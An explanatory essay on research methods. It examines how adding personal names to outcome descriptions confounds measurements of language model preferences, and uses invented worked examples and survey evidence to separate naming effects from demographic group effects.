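# Names as a Demographic Confound in Measuring What Language Models Value

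## How language model preferences are measured and what a name adds

Researchers usually measure what a language model values by asking it to choose between outcomes. They write a list of events or states of the world, called an outcome set, show the model two entries at a time, and infer a ranking from many such choices. The entries are short texts, and their writers must decide how much to say about the people in them. A personal name is an easy way to make an entry concrete, but it also suggests the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion. If the model's choices change when a name is added, the cause may be the extra detail, the group the name suggests, or both.

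Here is one outcome in three wordings:

- A child is cured of malaria.
- A seven-year-old girl is cured of malaria.
- Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria.

Replacing "a child" with "a seven-year-old girl" gives a reader more to picture, but it also states an age and a gender. "Aisha, seven" leaves the reader to infer the gender. The name is common among Muslims, so a reader may also guess at a religion and a part of the world. Even without a name or description, a child with malaria is likely to be African, because most malaria occurs in sub-Saharan Africa.

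No published experiment appears to have asked a model to choose between the same outcomes with and without names, varied the demographic groups the names suggest, and fitted utilities to the choices. The evidence comes from studies with similar designs, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of how preferences are measured.

### Forced choice

Several recent studies use the procedure from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, labels them Option A and Option B, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must respond with only "A" or "B", a forced choice that leaves it no way to express indifference. The team tested 23 models on a main set of 500 outcomes, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

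A single answer is weak evidence of a preference because language models generate text by sampling, so the same prompt can yield "A" on one run and "B" on the next. Some models also choose one letter more often, whatever it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues therefore sampled most prompts ten times, asked each question again with the options swapped, and pooled the counts. Suppose a model picks the malaria cure over a new bridge in nine runs of ten when the cure comes first, and in seven of ten when it comes second. The pooled frequency is 16 out of 20, or 0.8, which is the input to the next step.

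Pooling the two orders in which options are presented can hide a small preference. When GPT-4o chose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With 10,000 dollars on offer it took the money both times, and with 1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that fitted utilities predict held-out choices better with averaging over the two orders. That interpretation is plausible for the car, but if a name makes an outcome slightly more attractive and the model still answers "A" both times, the pooled frequency stays at one half and doesn't show the preference.

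Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They found large position biases in several of their 20 models, so they estimate the bias as a separate term and remove it from the scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the option labels, which should each be one half if the model is indifferent and unbiased. Where developers expose these probabilities, they seem better for studying names, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is plain in the probabilities but easy to miss in ten samples.

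### From choices to utilities

Choice frequencies are rarely perfectly consistent with each other, so researchers fit a random-utility model to them. It gives each outcome a score with some noise around it, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one outcome wins. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the approach to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927, and mentions the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Wang and colleagues use, as a relative. Mazeika and colleagues use Thurstone's version. For two outcomes A and B (the outcomes themselves now, whichever letter they carry in the prompt),

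$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model picks A over B. Each outcome's utility varies each time the model is asked, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_A$ or $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2$ or $\sigma_B^2$. The variances add under the root because the formula treats the two utilities as independent. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts any number into a probability, so zero becomes one half and large positive numbers come close to one.

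With $\mu_A = 1$, $\mu_B = 0.5$ and both $\sigma$ equal to 1, the fraction is about 0.35 and the model should pick A roughly 64 per cent of the time. Halving both $\sigma$ raises this to 76 per cent, even though the averages are unchanged. Adding the same constant to every average changes no prediction, so a utility of 1.3 for Aisha's cure is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes.

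*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes the noise term $\sigma$ at 1 for every outcome, which simplifies the fit. Suppose a name makes the model's answers about an outcome more consistent without changing the outcome's average utility, $\mu$. The full formula can represent this as a smaller $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ fixed, the fit can only account for the change by adjusting $\mu$, so an outcome that already wins most of its comparisons will seem to have gained value.

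Researchers don't need to ask about every pair of outcomes. A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, and *Pre-training interventions* uses only 12,500 comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs, then add pairs whose fitted averages are close and whose outcomes have been compared few times so far. The fit can therefore place "a child is cured of malaria" and "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria" on one scale even if the model never sees them side by side. This is probably an advantage, because side by side the two differ only in how they describe the child, and a model trained to avoid discrimination may recognise that kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o, if asked directly, may deny the preferences between countries' populations that their exchange rates imply.

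A good fit shows that a model's choices are consistent with one another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports held-out accuracy above 0.85 in all 28 of its fits, but also finds a gap between utility and behaviour when models are told that a sponsor will fund a given outcome if their work wins a competition. Names face a more basic limit, because the fitted $\mu$ belongs to a whole string of words and accuracy on held-out pairs does not show which words produced its value.

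### Why researchers make outcomes concrete

There is a case for including names, even though leaving them out might seem safer. Social scientists were debating how much detail a survey question should include before language models existed, and *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, reviews that debate. Supporters of detail argue that people given a sparse description may each fill in the missing details differently. They also expect a realistic description to prompt the kind of thinking a real decision would. A name can add to that realism, since patients and applicants outside the laboratory generally have one.

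Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about work on language models. They describe the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* as mostly "abstract or unrealistic", citing the kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty as examples. They instead offer the model real tasks and make it carry out the one it picks. This works for tasks such as alphabetising a list, but a researcher cannot have a model cure a child on request. For outcomes in other people's lives, the most obvious way left to make the choice realistic is to describe the outcome more fully. *Utility Engineering* includes the outcome "You save a child from terminal illness", and a researcher who wanted to make that more concrete would very likely begin by giving the child an age and a name.

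Added detail can change a model's answers regardless of which group it suggests. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added context to moral dilemmas and found that most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule. The added context described consequences, emotions and relationships, which can be reasons to choose differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of concrete detail. In people, extra context can also weaken the effect being studied. When Brutger and colleagues reran established survey experiments with longer vignettes, the effects shrank, apparently because respondents were less able to recall the part that mattered.

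### The confound

A confound is something that changes along with the factor a researcher means to study and could produce the observed result by itself. In the malaria example, the researcher means to vary vividness, which is how concrete and individual a description is, regardless of the person's group. The name changes vividness, but it is also a demographic cue, a part of the description from which a reader can infer the person's gender, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

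Psychologists encountered this problem earlier, in research on the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one described individual than to a statistically described group in equal need. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, list vividness as one of four possible causes and tie it to details such as pictures and family information. They also explain that the effect is hard to demonstrate because identifying a victim usually gives people information about the victim, and they may be responding to that information. A name is information of this kind, even when the researcher considers it incidental.

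Language models add a complication because they can infer whatever a prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper and varied only the prices of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the normal level. When they asked the model to fill in the missing facts, it gave higher prices for both the shopper's last purchase and the competing product when the listed price was higher. The simulated demand curve rose and then fell, while the curve from about a thousand human respondents had the usual downward slope. If a prompt says "Aisha" instead of "a child", the model may likewise assume a different country, a poorer household or a more distant hospital. Any of these assumptions could affect how much a cure seems to matter.

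Editing a prompt can itself change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1 per cent of its answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase condition, the 14.9 per cent would have looked like sensitivity to gender. These rates count changes in either direction, so they do not rule out a small but consistent shift in one direction. The same method did detect such a shift in a separate test on occupational biographies.

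The version without a name is not a clean baseline either. *DAIQ* (2025) gave models questions that state nothing about who is asking and found that they inferred demographic traits anyway, defaulting to male and White. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared responses written with and without stated traits and found the smallest differences for personas whose traits included being middle-aged, native-born and Caucasian. Both studies tested the people taking part in a conversation, not the beneficiary of an outcome, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model treats "a child" as a child of no particular group.

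The naming effect and the group effect are different quantities. The naming effect is the average change in an outcome's utility when a name is added, taken over a stated name pool (the list of names a study draws from). The definition requires a pool because a result for "Aisha" alone might be due to anything about that name. The group effect is the difference in utility between otherwise identical outcomes whose beneficiaries appear to belong to different groups. Comparing "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria" with "Emily, seven, is cured of malaria" provides evidence about the group effect, because both children have names and the descriptions are about equally vivid. A single such pair is weak evidence, since two names differ in more than the groups they suggest.

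### Ordinary names and the names of public figures

An ordinary name suggests that a person belongs to a demographic group but does not establish it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) took first names from North Carolina voter records and used a name as a cue for a combination of gender and ethnicity only if at least 90 per cent of the registered voters with that name fit the combination. Up to a tenth of them could therefore fall outside it. A name is also a different cue from a plain statement of the group, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that conclusions about group differences often depend on which cue the researcher used.

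A well-known person's name works differently because it brings in facts about that person. "Geoffrey Hinton is cured of malaria" concerns a pioneer of deep learning with a public record of work and opinions, and a model's choice may reflect any of that. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give some evidence about the mechanism. They found directions in models' internal activations that track whether the model recognises an entity. By manipulating these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for entities it did not.

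Language models know fewer people by name than one might expect. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of people and products and scored each by the share of models that could state a specific, correct fact beyond what the question gave away. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, scored 1.00. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, and invented people scored 0.02 or less. Most private individuals would presumably score near the bottom, so a full name picked from ordinary life will seldom call up facts about a particular person.

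First names on their own are less safe, because a model may associate one with a famous person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave GPT2-XL the single word "Donald", and the model put a probability of 70.8 per cent on "Trump" as the next word. When the name came at the end of a sentence introducing a best friend, the figure was still 34.1 per cent. GPT2-XL is very old and current models use context much better, so the size of the effect has probably changed. But a pool of first names may still contain a few that are strongly associated with one person, and these could shift the average for a whole group. Adding an age can help, since a seven-year-old Aisha is unlikely to be someone famous.

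## How a naming effect and a group effect combine in one measured number

Suppose an outcome set contains both "A seven-year-old is cured of malaria" and "Aisha, seven, is cured of malaria", and the second comes out with the higher utility. Both versions give the age, so only the name differs. One way to take the gap between the two utilities apart is to write the utility of the named outcome as a sum:

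$$U = \beta + \nu + \gamma + \eta + \iota + \delta$$

- $\beta$ is the base value, the utility of the version without a name.
- $\nu$ is the naming effect, averaged over the name pool.
- $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are what the suggested gender and the suggested ethnicity add.
- $\iota$ is the interaction, anything that a combination such as "girl of this ethnicity" adds beyond its two parts.
- $\delta$ is the name-specific effect, what "Aisha" adds beyond other names that suggest the same gender and ethnicity.

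The gender and ethnicity terms measure distance from the pool's average. If half the names are girls' names and these lie $\gamma$ above the average, the boys' names lie $\gamma$ below it. The group effect is the difference between the two, or $2\gamma$.

A researcher cannot separate these terms using a single name. Subtracting the unnamed utility from Aisha's leaves $\nu + \gamma + \eta + \iota + \delta$, one measured number for five unknowns. Adding outcomes doesn't help if Aisha is the beneficiary in all of them, because each difference contains the same sum. If the researcher writes each outcome only once, with its own name and no unnamed version, the name's effect is also mixed with the value of the outcome, so a high utility for "Connor wins a scholarship" may come from the scholarship.

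Researchers deal with this by assuming that some of the terms are zero, often without saying so. In *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, Butler and Homola write that most experiments that use names to signal race assume people respond to the name solely because of the race it signals. They call this the excludability assumption. In the sum above, it means that $\delta$ is zero and $\eta$ contains only race. (The naming effect cancels out because everyone in such an experiment has a name.) Researchers who study vividness by adding "Aisha" to one version assume instead that $\gamma$, $\eta$ and $\iota$ are all zero.

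There is direct evidence that $\delta$ is not zero for language models. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven mostly small models choose among five invented family doctors. They randomly varied ratings, fees and other attributes, and used names to suggest two genders and five ethnicities, with four first names and four surnames for each of the ten combinations. A planned check showed that the particular name within a combination affected the models' choices (p < 0.001), and they warn that their group estimates are confounded with the familiarity of individual names.

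Some of this name-specific variation is probably predictable. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) analysed which names models pick when shown several. The order of the names mattered most, followed by gender, the age a name suggests, popularity and race. If one ethnic group's names are on average rarer than another's, or suggest younger people, part of what looks like $\eta$ comes from popularity or age.

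### A worked example with four names

The following figures are invented. A model compares five versions of the malaria outcome with one fixed reference, such as a new bridge. Emily and Connor stand for names that suggest a white child, and Aisha and Omar stand for names that suggest an Arab child.

If the standard deviation of the utility difference is set to 1, inverting the Thurstonian formula converts a choice frequency into a difference in average utility, measured in probit units. A frequency of 60 per cent becomes 0.253, because $\Phi(0.253) = 0.60$. The utility of the bridge is in every row, so it cancels when one version is subtracted from another.

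| Version | Suggested group | Chosen over the bridge | Probit units | Difference from unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven-year-old | none stated | 60% | 0.253 | – |
| Emily, seven | white girl | 60% | 0.253 | 0.000 |
| Connor, seven | white boy | 52% | 0.050 | −0.203 |
| Aisha, seven | Arab girl | 80% | 0.842 | 0.588 |
| Omar, seven | Arab boy | 73% | 0.613 | 0.359 |

A researcher who used only the name Aisha would report that naming a child adds 0.588. A researcher who used only Emily would find no effect, and one who used only Connor would find a negative effect. The differences are calculated from unrounded values.

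With all four names the 0.588 comes apart. The naming effect is the average of the four differences, which is 0.186. The two Arab names average 0.474 above the unnamed version and the two white names 0.102 below it, a gap of 0.576. Half of that, 0.288, is the ethnicity term for Aisha. The girls' names beat the boys' names by 0.216 on average, so the gender term is 0.108. These three add up to 0.582 and leave a remainder of 0.006:

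$$0.588 = 0.186 + 0.288 + 0.108 + 0.006$$

Less than a third of the apparent naming effect is therefore the naming effect as defined over this pool.

The remainder is small, but with one name in each cell it combines the interaction with name-specific effects. It could be the sum of a large positive interaction and a large negative effect of the name "Aisha". Name-specific effects also change the other terms. If "Aisha" alone had an extra 0.2 because of an association with a famous person, each of the four terms would include 0.05 of it, and a reader could not detect this from the table.

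A second name in each cell partly solves the problem, because two girls' names from the same ethnic group share every term except $\delta$. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names per group in their main set of medical cases because, they note, the peculiarities of a single name can't be distinguished from a group effect. Two names still give only a rough idea of how much names in a cell vary.

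If each percentage in the table came from 20 answers, sampling error alone would give the naming effect a standard error of about 0.32, far larger than the effect itself. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error falls to about 0.045. Most of this error comes from the single unnamed version, because the named side averages over four versions, so it helps to collect more answers for the unnamed one. Extra answers don't remove $\delta$, because they still reflect the peculiarities of the same four names.

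### From a utility shift to an exchange rate

A shift of 0.588 means little to most readers, and it is tempting to restate it as a number of children. Mazeika and colleagues do this kind of conversion for countries, religions and individuals. They ask the model about different quantities $N$ of a good and fit a curve to the utilities:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Here $b$ is the utility of one unit, and $a$ says how quickly utility grows with quantity. Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount. Take $a = 0.5$ for unnamed children cured of malaria. One unnamed child then has utility $b$, two have $b + 0.347$, and one Aisha has $b + 0.588$. To find how many unnamed children the fitted curve treats as equal to one Aisha, set $0.5 \ln N = 0.588$, which gives

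$$N = \exp(0.588 / 0.5) \approx 3.2$$

The naming effect alone gives a factor of $\exp(0.186/0.5)$, or about 1.45. The same conversion gives 1.78 for the ethnicity term, 1.24 for the gender term and 1.01 for the remainder. Because terms that add in utility multiply in the exchange rate, the product of the four factors is the original 3.2. It would be correct to say that, in these choices, the model values one Aisha as much as 3.2 unnamed children. It would be wrong to call 3.2 the value of a name or the value the model puts on Arab children.

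The rate depends heavily on $a$. The same utility gap of 0.588 makes one Aisha equal to 10.5 unnamed children if $a = 0.25$, but only 1.8 if $a = 1$. Published rates depend on $a$ too. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. A rate of ten corresponds to a utility gap of $2.3a$, so readers can't tell whether the gap is large or the curve is flat unless they know the slope of the curve.

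Flat curves are a realistic worry. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that in donation tasks, the average gift from 16 language models fell from 3.29 to 2.38 dollars as the number of victims rose from one to three million, and two models showed no sensitivity to the number. Donations are a different measure from forced choices, but a utility curve with that shape would have a slope of zero or less and no meaningful exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues drop a good from this analysis when the logarithmic curve fits it badly. This removes irregular curves but can leave in nearly flat ones, because a nearly flat line can fit very well.

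The same problem appears when the unit is money. Gillani and Baig divide each effect on the choice of doctor by the effect of a one-dollar change in the fee. In their pooled results, a woman's name is worth a fee discount of $12.50. The figure is $31.40 for an imaginary patient who has just moved to town, and $2.40 for one who is uninsured and pays out of pocket, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The value of a better patient rating also drops, from $366 to $47. This suggests that much of the difference comes from how much the fee matters for each patient, and less from the name.

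*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) notes that a Thurstonian fit determines utilities only up to an affine transformation, so their zero and scale are arbitrary. The difference between named and unnamed versions therefore has a fixed meaning only if both are in the same fit. Within one fit, the ratio of the shift to $a$ doesn't depend on the scale, because stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. For example, if the noise term of each utility is fixed at 1, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Aisha's shift would become 0.832 and $a$ would become 0.707, but the exchange rate would still be 3.2.

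The number of unnamed children in an outcome can vary, but "three Aishas" is not a sensible outcome, so a named child supplies only a single point rather than a curve. The conversion therefore has to use the curve for unnamed children, and its result depends on the model's assumptions about who those children are.

### Who the unnamed child is

The sum at the start of this section treats the unnamed version as a neutral base. But a model may read "a seven-year-old" as a particular kind of child, in which case $\beta$ already contains some group effects. Let $p_c$ be the share of the name pool in cell $c$ (white girls, say), $q_c$ the probability with which the model takes the unnamed child to belong to that cell, and $G_c$ the combined gender, ethnicity and interaction terms for the cell. Then

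$$\nu = v + \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\, G_c$$

where $v$ is the part of the naming effect that comes from having a name at all, which is the part a study of vividness is after. The sum vanishes if the model's assumptions match the make-up of the pool. Otherwise the naming effect also records a change in who the child seems to be.

In the invented data, $v$ varies widely with the group the model assumes. If the model reads "a seven-year-old" as a white boy, the comparison that holds the group constant is with Connor, and $v$ is −0.203, so names make the outcome slightly less attractive. If the model assumes a white girl, $v$ is zero. If it assumes an Arab boy, $v$ is 0.359, and for an Arab girl it is 0.588. The estimate of 0.186 equals $v$ if the model assumes an even mixture of the four, or another mixture with the same average. All these assumptions fit the same five percentages, so further sampling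 cannot show which one is correct.

*DAIQ* explicitly asked models to guess who had written neutral questions and found a male and white default, though not in every model. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed in nearly every case, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The guesses also favoured well-off, urban and highly educated authors. However, a model that can make such a guess on request may not make it when choosing between outcomes.

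Evidence from ordinary judgements points the same way on race but is less clear on gender. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the labels people from different groups gave to texts with the labels models gave when not told whose view to take. Most models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Gender differences were below 0.01 on average. For age, the pretrained models were generally closest to the oldest group, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* also found no consistent gender default in its main comparison. When no traits were stated, two of the five models gave answers closest to those for men, and two others gave answers closest to those for women.

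None of these studies tested what models assume by default about the beneficiary of an outcome, and the outcome itself probably matters more than any general default. A malaria cure suggests a beneficiary in Africa, while a place at a Swiss ski academy suggests one from somewhere else. If the default changes with the outcome, the naming effect will too, even when the name itself contributes the same amount each time.

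The naming effect also depends on how the pool of names is weighted. It falls from 0.186 to 0.042 when Emily and Connor together make up three-quarters of the pool instead of half, and to −0.102 when they are the only names.

Contrasts between groups do not use the unnamed version. The difference of 0.576 between the Arab and the white names therefore stays the same whatever the model assumes about "a seven-year-old", though it still depends on which names represent each group, because of $\delta$. Gillani and Baig gave every doctor a name, and Young and Matthews compared every patient with a white man in the same medical case. Both designs can estimate group effects without knowing the default, but for the same reason neither can measure the effect of adding a name.

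One way to check whether a model defaults to one group is to compare the neutral version with the average of the versions that specify a group. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) made this comparison for gender, using a profile of Alex Wilson with male, female or neutral pronouns. The neutral version did not differ significantly from the average of the other two, and the estimated difference was tiny. But the male and female versions did not differ significantly from each other either. When two groups score about the same, the neutral version will too, whichever group the model defaults to, so this check can detect a default only when the groups' scores differ.

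### Crossing labels with names

A better way to control the default is to state the group outright. The researcher writes each outcome in four versions, with or without an explicit label and with or without a name. Here is the pattern for Aisha, again with invented figures:

| | No name | Name |
|---|---|---|
| No label | "A seven-year-old": 60%, 0.253 | "Aisha, seven": 80%, 0.842 |
| Label | "A seven-year-old Arab girl": 74%, 0.643 | "Aisha, a seven-year-old Arab girl": 80%, 0.842 |

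In the top row, the name adds the same 0.588 as before. In the bottom row it adds only 0.198, because the child is already described as an Arab girl. This second figure is much closer to what a researcher means by the effect of a name, since both versions describe a child of the same gender and ethnicity, and the model's default assumption no longer affects the comparison. In the top row, the name adds the other 0.390 by suggesting a group, relative to that default. In this example the label alone also adds 0.390, and adding it to "Aisha" changes nothing, as expected if the name and the label convey the same information.

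The 0.198 still includes any effect specific to the name "Aisha". If the right-hand column had several names for Arab girls, the average of the bottom-row differences would estimate the naming effect for that group, and their spread would show how much the effect varies between names.

The design assumes that, once a label is given, the name conveys nothing more about the person. This is doubtful, because names also convey social class (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022, *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*). If the model treats Aisha as poorer than the average Arab girl and prefers to help the poor, this preference will appear in the bottom row as part of the naming effect. The label could also state the family's income, but there is always something else a name might suggest. The design also assumes that the label and the name refer to the same group.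 "Aisha" is common in Nigeria and Pakistan, and if the model treats the unlabelled Aisha as Nigerian, the label "Arab" adds new information.

The other main assumption is that the label has the same effect with and without a name. The label is itself a detail, and if a second detail has less effect than the first, the bottom row will understate the effect of adding a name to an otherwise bare description. Young and Matthews suggest that an explicit statement of race could also trigger a careful response that models learned in training, and that a name might not. A model that responded to every labelled child with the same neutrality would show almost no naming effect in the bottom row, however much names affected its responses to unlabelled outcomes.

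Existing comparisons of cues give some reason for concern. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how a model's advice on each question changed when the prompt gave the user's name or stated the user's group, compared with a prompt with no cue. Names and labels for the same group produced similar but far from identical changes (correlation of about 0.84). Names for Black and white users produced almost the same changes (correlation of about 0.99).

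A large naming effect and a small group effect would produce that last figure. But the name appeared in a line that told the model what it remembered about the user, so the shared change may come from the presence of such a line. The study therefore can't show how much of the change is due to the names themselves. A correlation also doesn't detect a constant gap between the groups.

It tested labels and names separately. So did Young and Matthews, and so did *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), which ran the same moral dilemmas with stated groups and with names. Separate tests fill the top right and bottom left cells of the table. Without a version that has both a label and a name, there is no estimate of what a name adds once the group is known.

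### When the effects do not add

The sum at the start assumes that a name has the same effect for everyone, which may be false. A name might have a larger effect for a child from a group that the model would otherwise treat as a statistic, or for a child from a group that appears in many stories in its training data. Raiyan's donation experiments hint at the second possibility, because identifying victims slightly widened the gap between culturally near and distant ones.

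Data on named children alone cannot test the assumption. In the four-name example, every Arab child the model sees has a name, so two explanations fit the data. The model may prefer to help Arab children whether or not they have names, or it may be indifferent between the groups until a name appears and then respond more strongly to "Aisha" and "Omar". Either would produce an ethnicity term of 0.288, so that term measures the effect of ethnicity only among named children.

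Group labels separate the two effects, because they let a researcher measure the naming effect within each group. Suppose the model chooses "a seven-year-old white girl" over the bridge 60 per cent of the time, and chooses "Emily, a seven-year-old white girl" at the same rate. The name then adds nothing for the white girl and 0.198 for the Arab girl. The average, 0.099, describes neither of them, and it would change if the researcher put more Arab names in the pool. With $a = 0.5$, one named Arab girl would equal 1.5 unnamed Arab girls, while one named white girl would equal one unnamed white girl. In such a case, an accurate report would give a naming effect for each group and no single figure for names in general.

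Detecting such a difference takes more data than estimating the average. With 1,000 answers to each of the four labelled versions, the standard error of the difference between the two naming effects would be about 0.08, so even a gap of 0.198 would be only moderately clear. If a small study finds no interaction, that is weak evidence that the effects add. A study would also need several names per group to show that the difference is due to the groups and not just to the names Aisha and Emily.

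Whether effects add also depends on the scale. In the four-name table, Emily scores 8 percentage points higher than Connor, and Aisha scores 7 points higher than Omar, so being a girl seems to matter slightly less among the Arab names. In probit units, the gaps are 0.203 and 0.229, so it seems to matter slightly more. The comparison reverses even though the choices are the same, because a given difference in utility produces a smaller difference in percentages as they near 100.

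Gillani and Baig took precautions against this. Their main estimates are in percentage points, and they treated one planned interaction, between a doctor's rating and the number of reviews, as confirmed only if it also appeared in a logit model, whose utility scale is much like the probit one. They found no significant interaction for gender and ethnicity after correcting for multiple tests, though the uncorrected p-value was 0.05. This supports adding $\gamma$ and $\eta$ for doctors' names and the models they tested. The experiment didn't test whether $\nu$ can be added too, because every doctor in it had a name.

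## Surveys of what names signal

The four-name example treats "Aisha" as suggesting an Arab child, but American researchers have used the same name to suggest a Black woman. Gaddis (2017) included it among the Black names shown to survey respondents in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, and *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses "Aisha Jefferson". Most of the evidence on what readers infer from a name comes from surveys of people.

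### How reliably people read race from a name

Gaddis recruited 7,881 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 20 first names from a list of 200, either alone or with a surname, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each. He took the names from New York birth records and, with two exceptions, classified a name as Black or white if more than half of the mothers who chose it were of that race. The table shows the share of answers that matched his classification.

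| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| First name only | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| With a surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| With a surname typical of the other group | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Names whose mothers had the least education | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Names whose mothers had the most education | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The last two rows compare the bottom and top quarters of each list and pool all the surname conditions. Responses varied widely between individual names. With a matching surname, more than 95 per cent of respondents read Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65 per cent read Bria and Lyric that way.

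When people misread the race a name is meant to signal, the measured difference between groups shrinks. If everyone who misreads a Black name takes it for white, and everyone who misreads a white name takes it for Black, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by $r_B + r_W - 1$, where $r_B$ and $r_W$ are the rates at which people recognise Black and white names correctly. With Gaddis's rates, an experiment that used first names alone would find about 62 per cent of the true effect, and one that added matching surnames would find about 75 per cent. These figures are rough, because some respondents named a third group or none.

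Using only the names that people recognise best makes the racial signal clearer, but it also widens the difference in social class between the Black and white names. The best-recognised Black names come from less educated mothers, while the best-recognised white names tend to come from more educated ones.

Full names do somewhat better, though still not perfectly. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, collected over 44,000 judgements of 600 full names from 4,026 respondents, or about 74 per name. The best-recognised white name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1 per cent. Wei Li was recognised as Asian 91 per cent of the time, Lakisha Jackson as Black 89.1 per cent, and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez as Hispanic 87.5 per cent each. Respondents correctly identified 85 per cent of names from their own group but 71 per cent of names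 from other groups. A rate from one population may therefore not hold for another, and it is even less certain to hold for a language model.

### Information equivalence

Even a name that everyone assigns to the right group can confound an experiment's results if it also changes other beliefs. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about its background. Their main example is a survey that describes a country as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Readers of the first version are more likely to picture a country in Europe, so their answers may reflect its location as well as its government.

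For names, let $B_i(\text{Aisha})$ be what reader $i$ believes about the child's family income, religion, birthplace and so on after reading "Aisha". Information equivalence requires

$$B_i(\text{Aisha}) = B_i(\text{Emily}) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

$B_i$ excludes beliefs about ethnicity because the experiment is meant to change them. If the condition fails, the difference between the two names may be unrelated to the effect of ethnicity. Assigning the names at random does not help, since the name itself changes the other beliefs.

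Dafoe and colleagues propose predicting where the condition will fail by assuming that readers know roughly which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. In the New York birth records, about 92 per cent of the mothers who chose DaQuan were Black, as were about the same share of those who chose Jabari. But only 12.8 per cent of DaQuan's mothers had attended college, against 56.8 per cent of Jabari's. A reader who knew these figures would draw the same conclusion about race from both names but very different conclusions about education. The condition would also fail if readers relied on stereotypes, though in a different pattern.

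In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) tested this with twelve men's names, each rated by about 65 people. For each group, the table shows the name that raters placed in the working or lower middle class least often and the name they placed there most often.

| Name | Read as the intended group | Working or lower middle class | Citizen by birth |
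|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Miller (white) | 91% | 17% | 84% |
| John Ryan (white) | 93% | 27% | 79% |
| Kobe Jefferson (Black) | 82% | 40% | 91% |
| Jamal Gaines (Black) | 85% | 58% | 80% |
| Joe Martinez (Hispanic) | 81% | 34% | 65% |
| Michael Gonzalez (Hispanic) | 82% | 60% | 52% |

Raters recognised the two Hispanic names about equally well but rated their class very differently. On that measure, Joe Martinez is closer to John Ryan than to Michael Gonzalez. The samples are small, with standard errors of up to 6 percentage points, but a 26-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The last column is striking because Landgrave and Weller gave the Hispanic surnames English first names to avoid suggesting a migrant. Replacing "Joe" with "Jose" raised the share of raters who thought the man was not a citizen by another 19 points.

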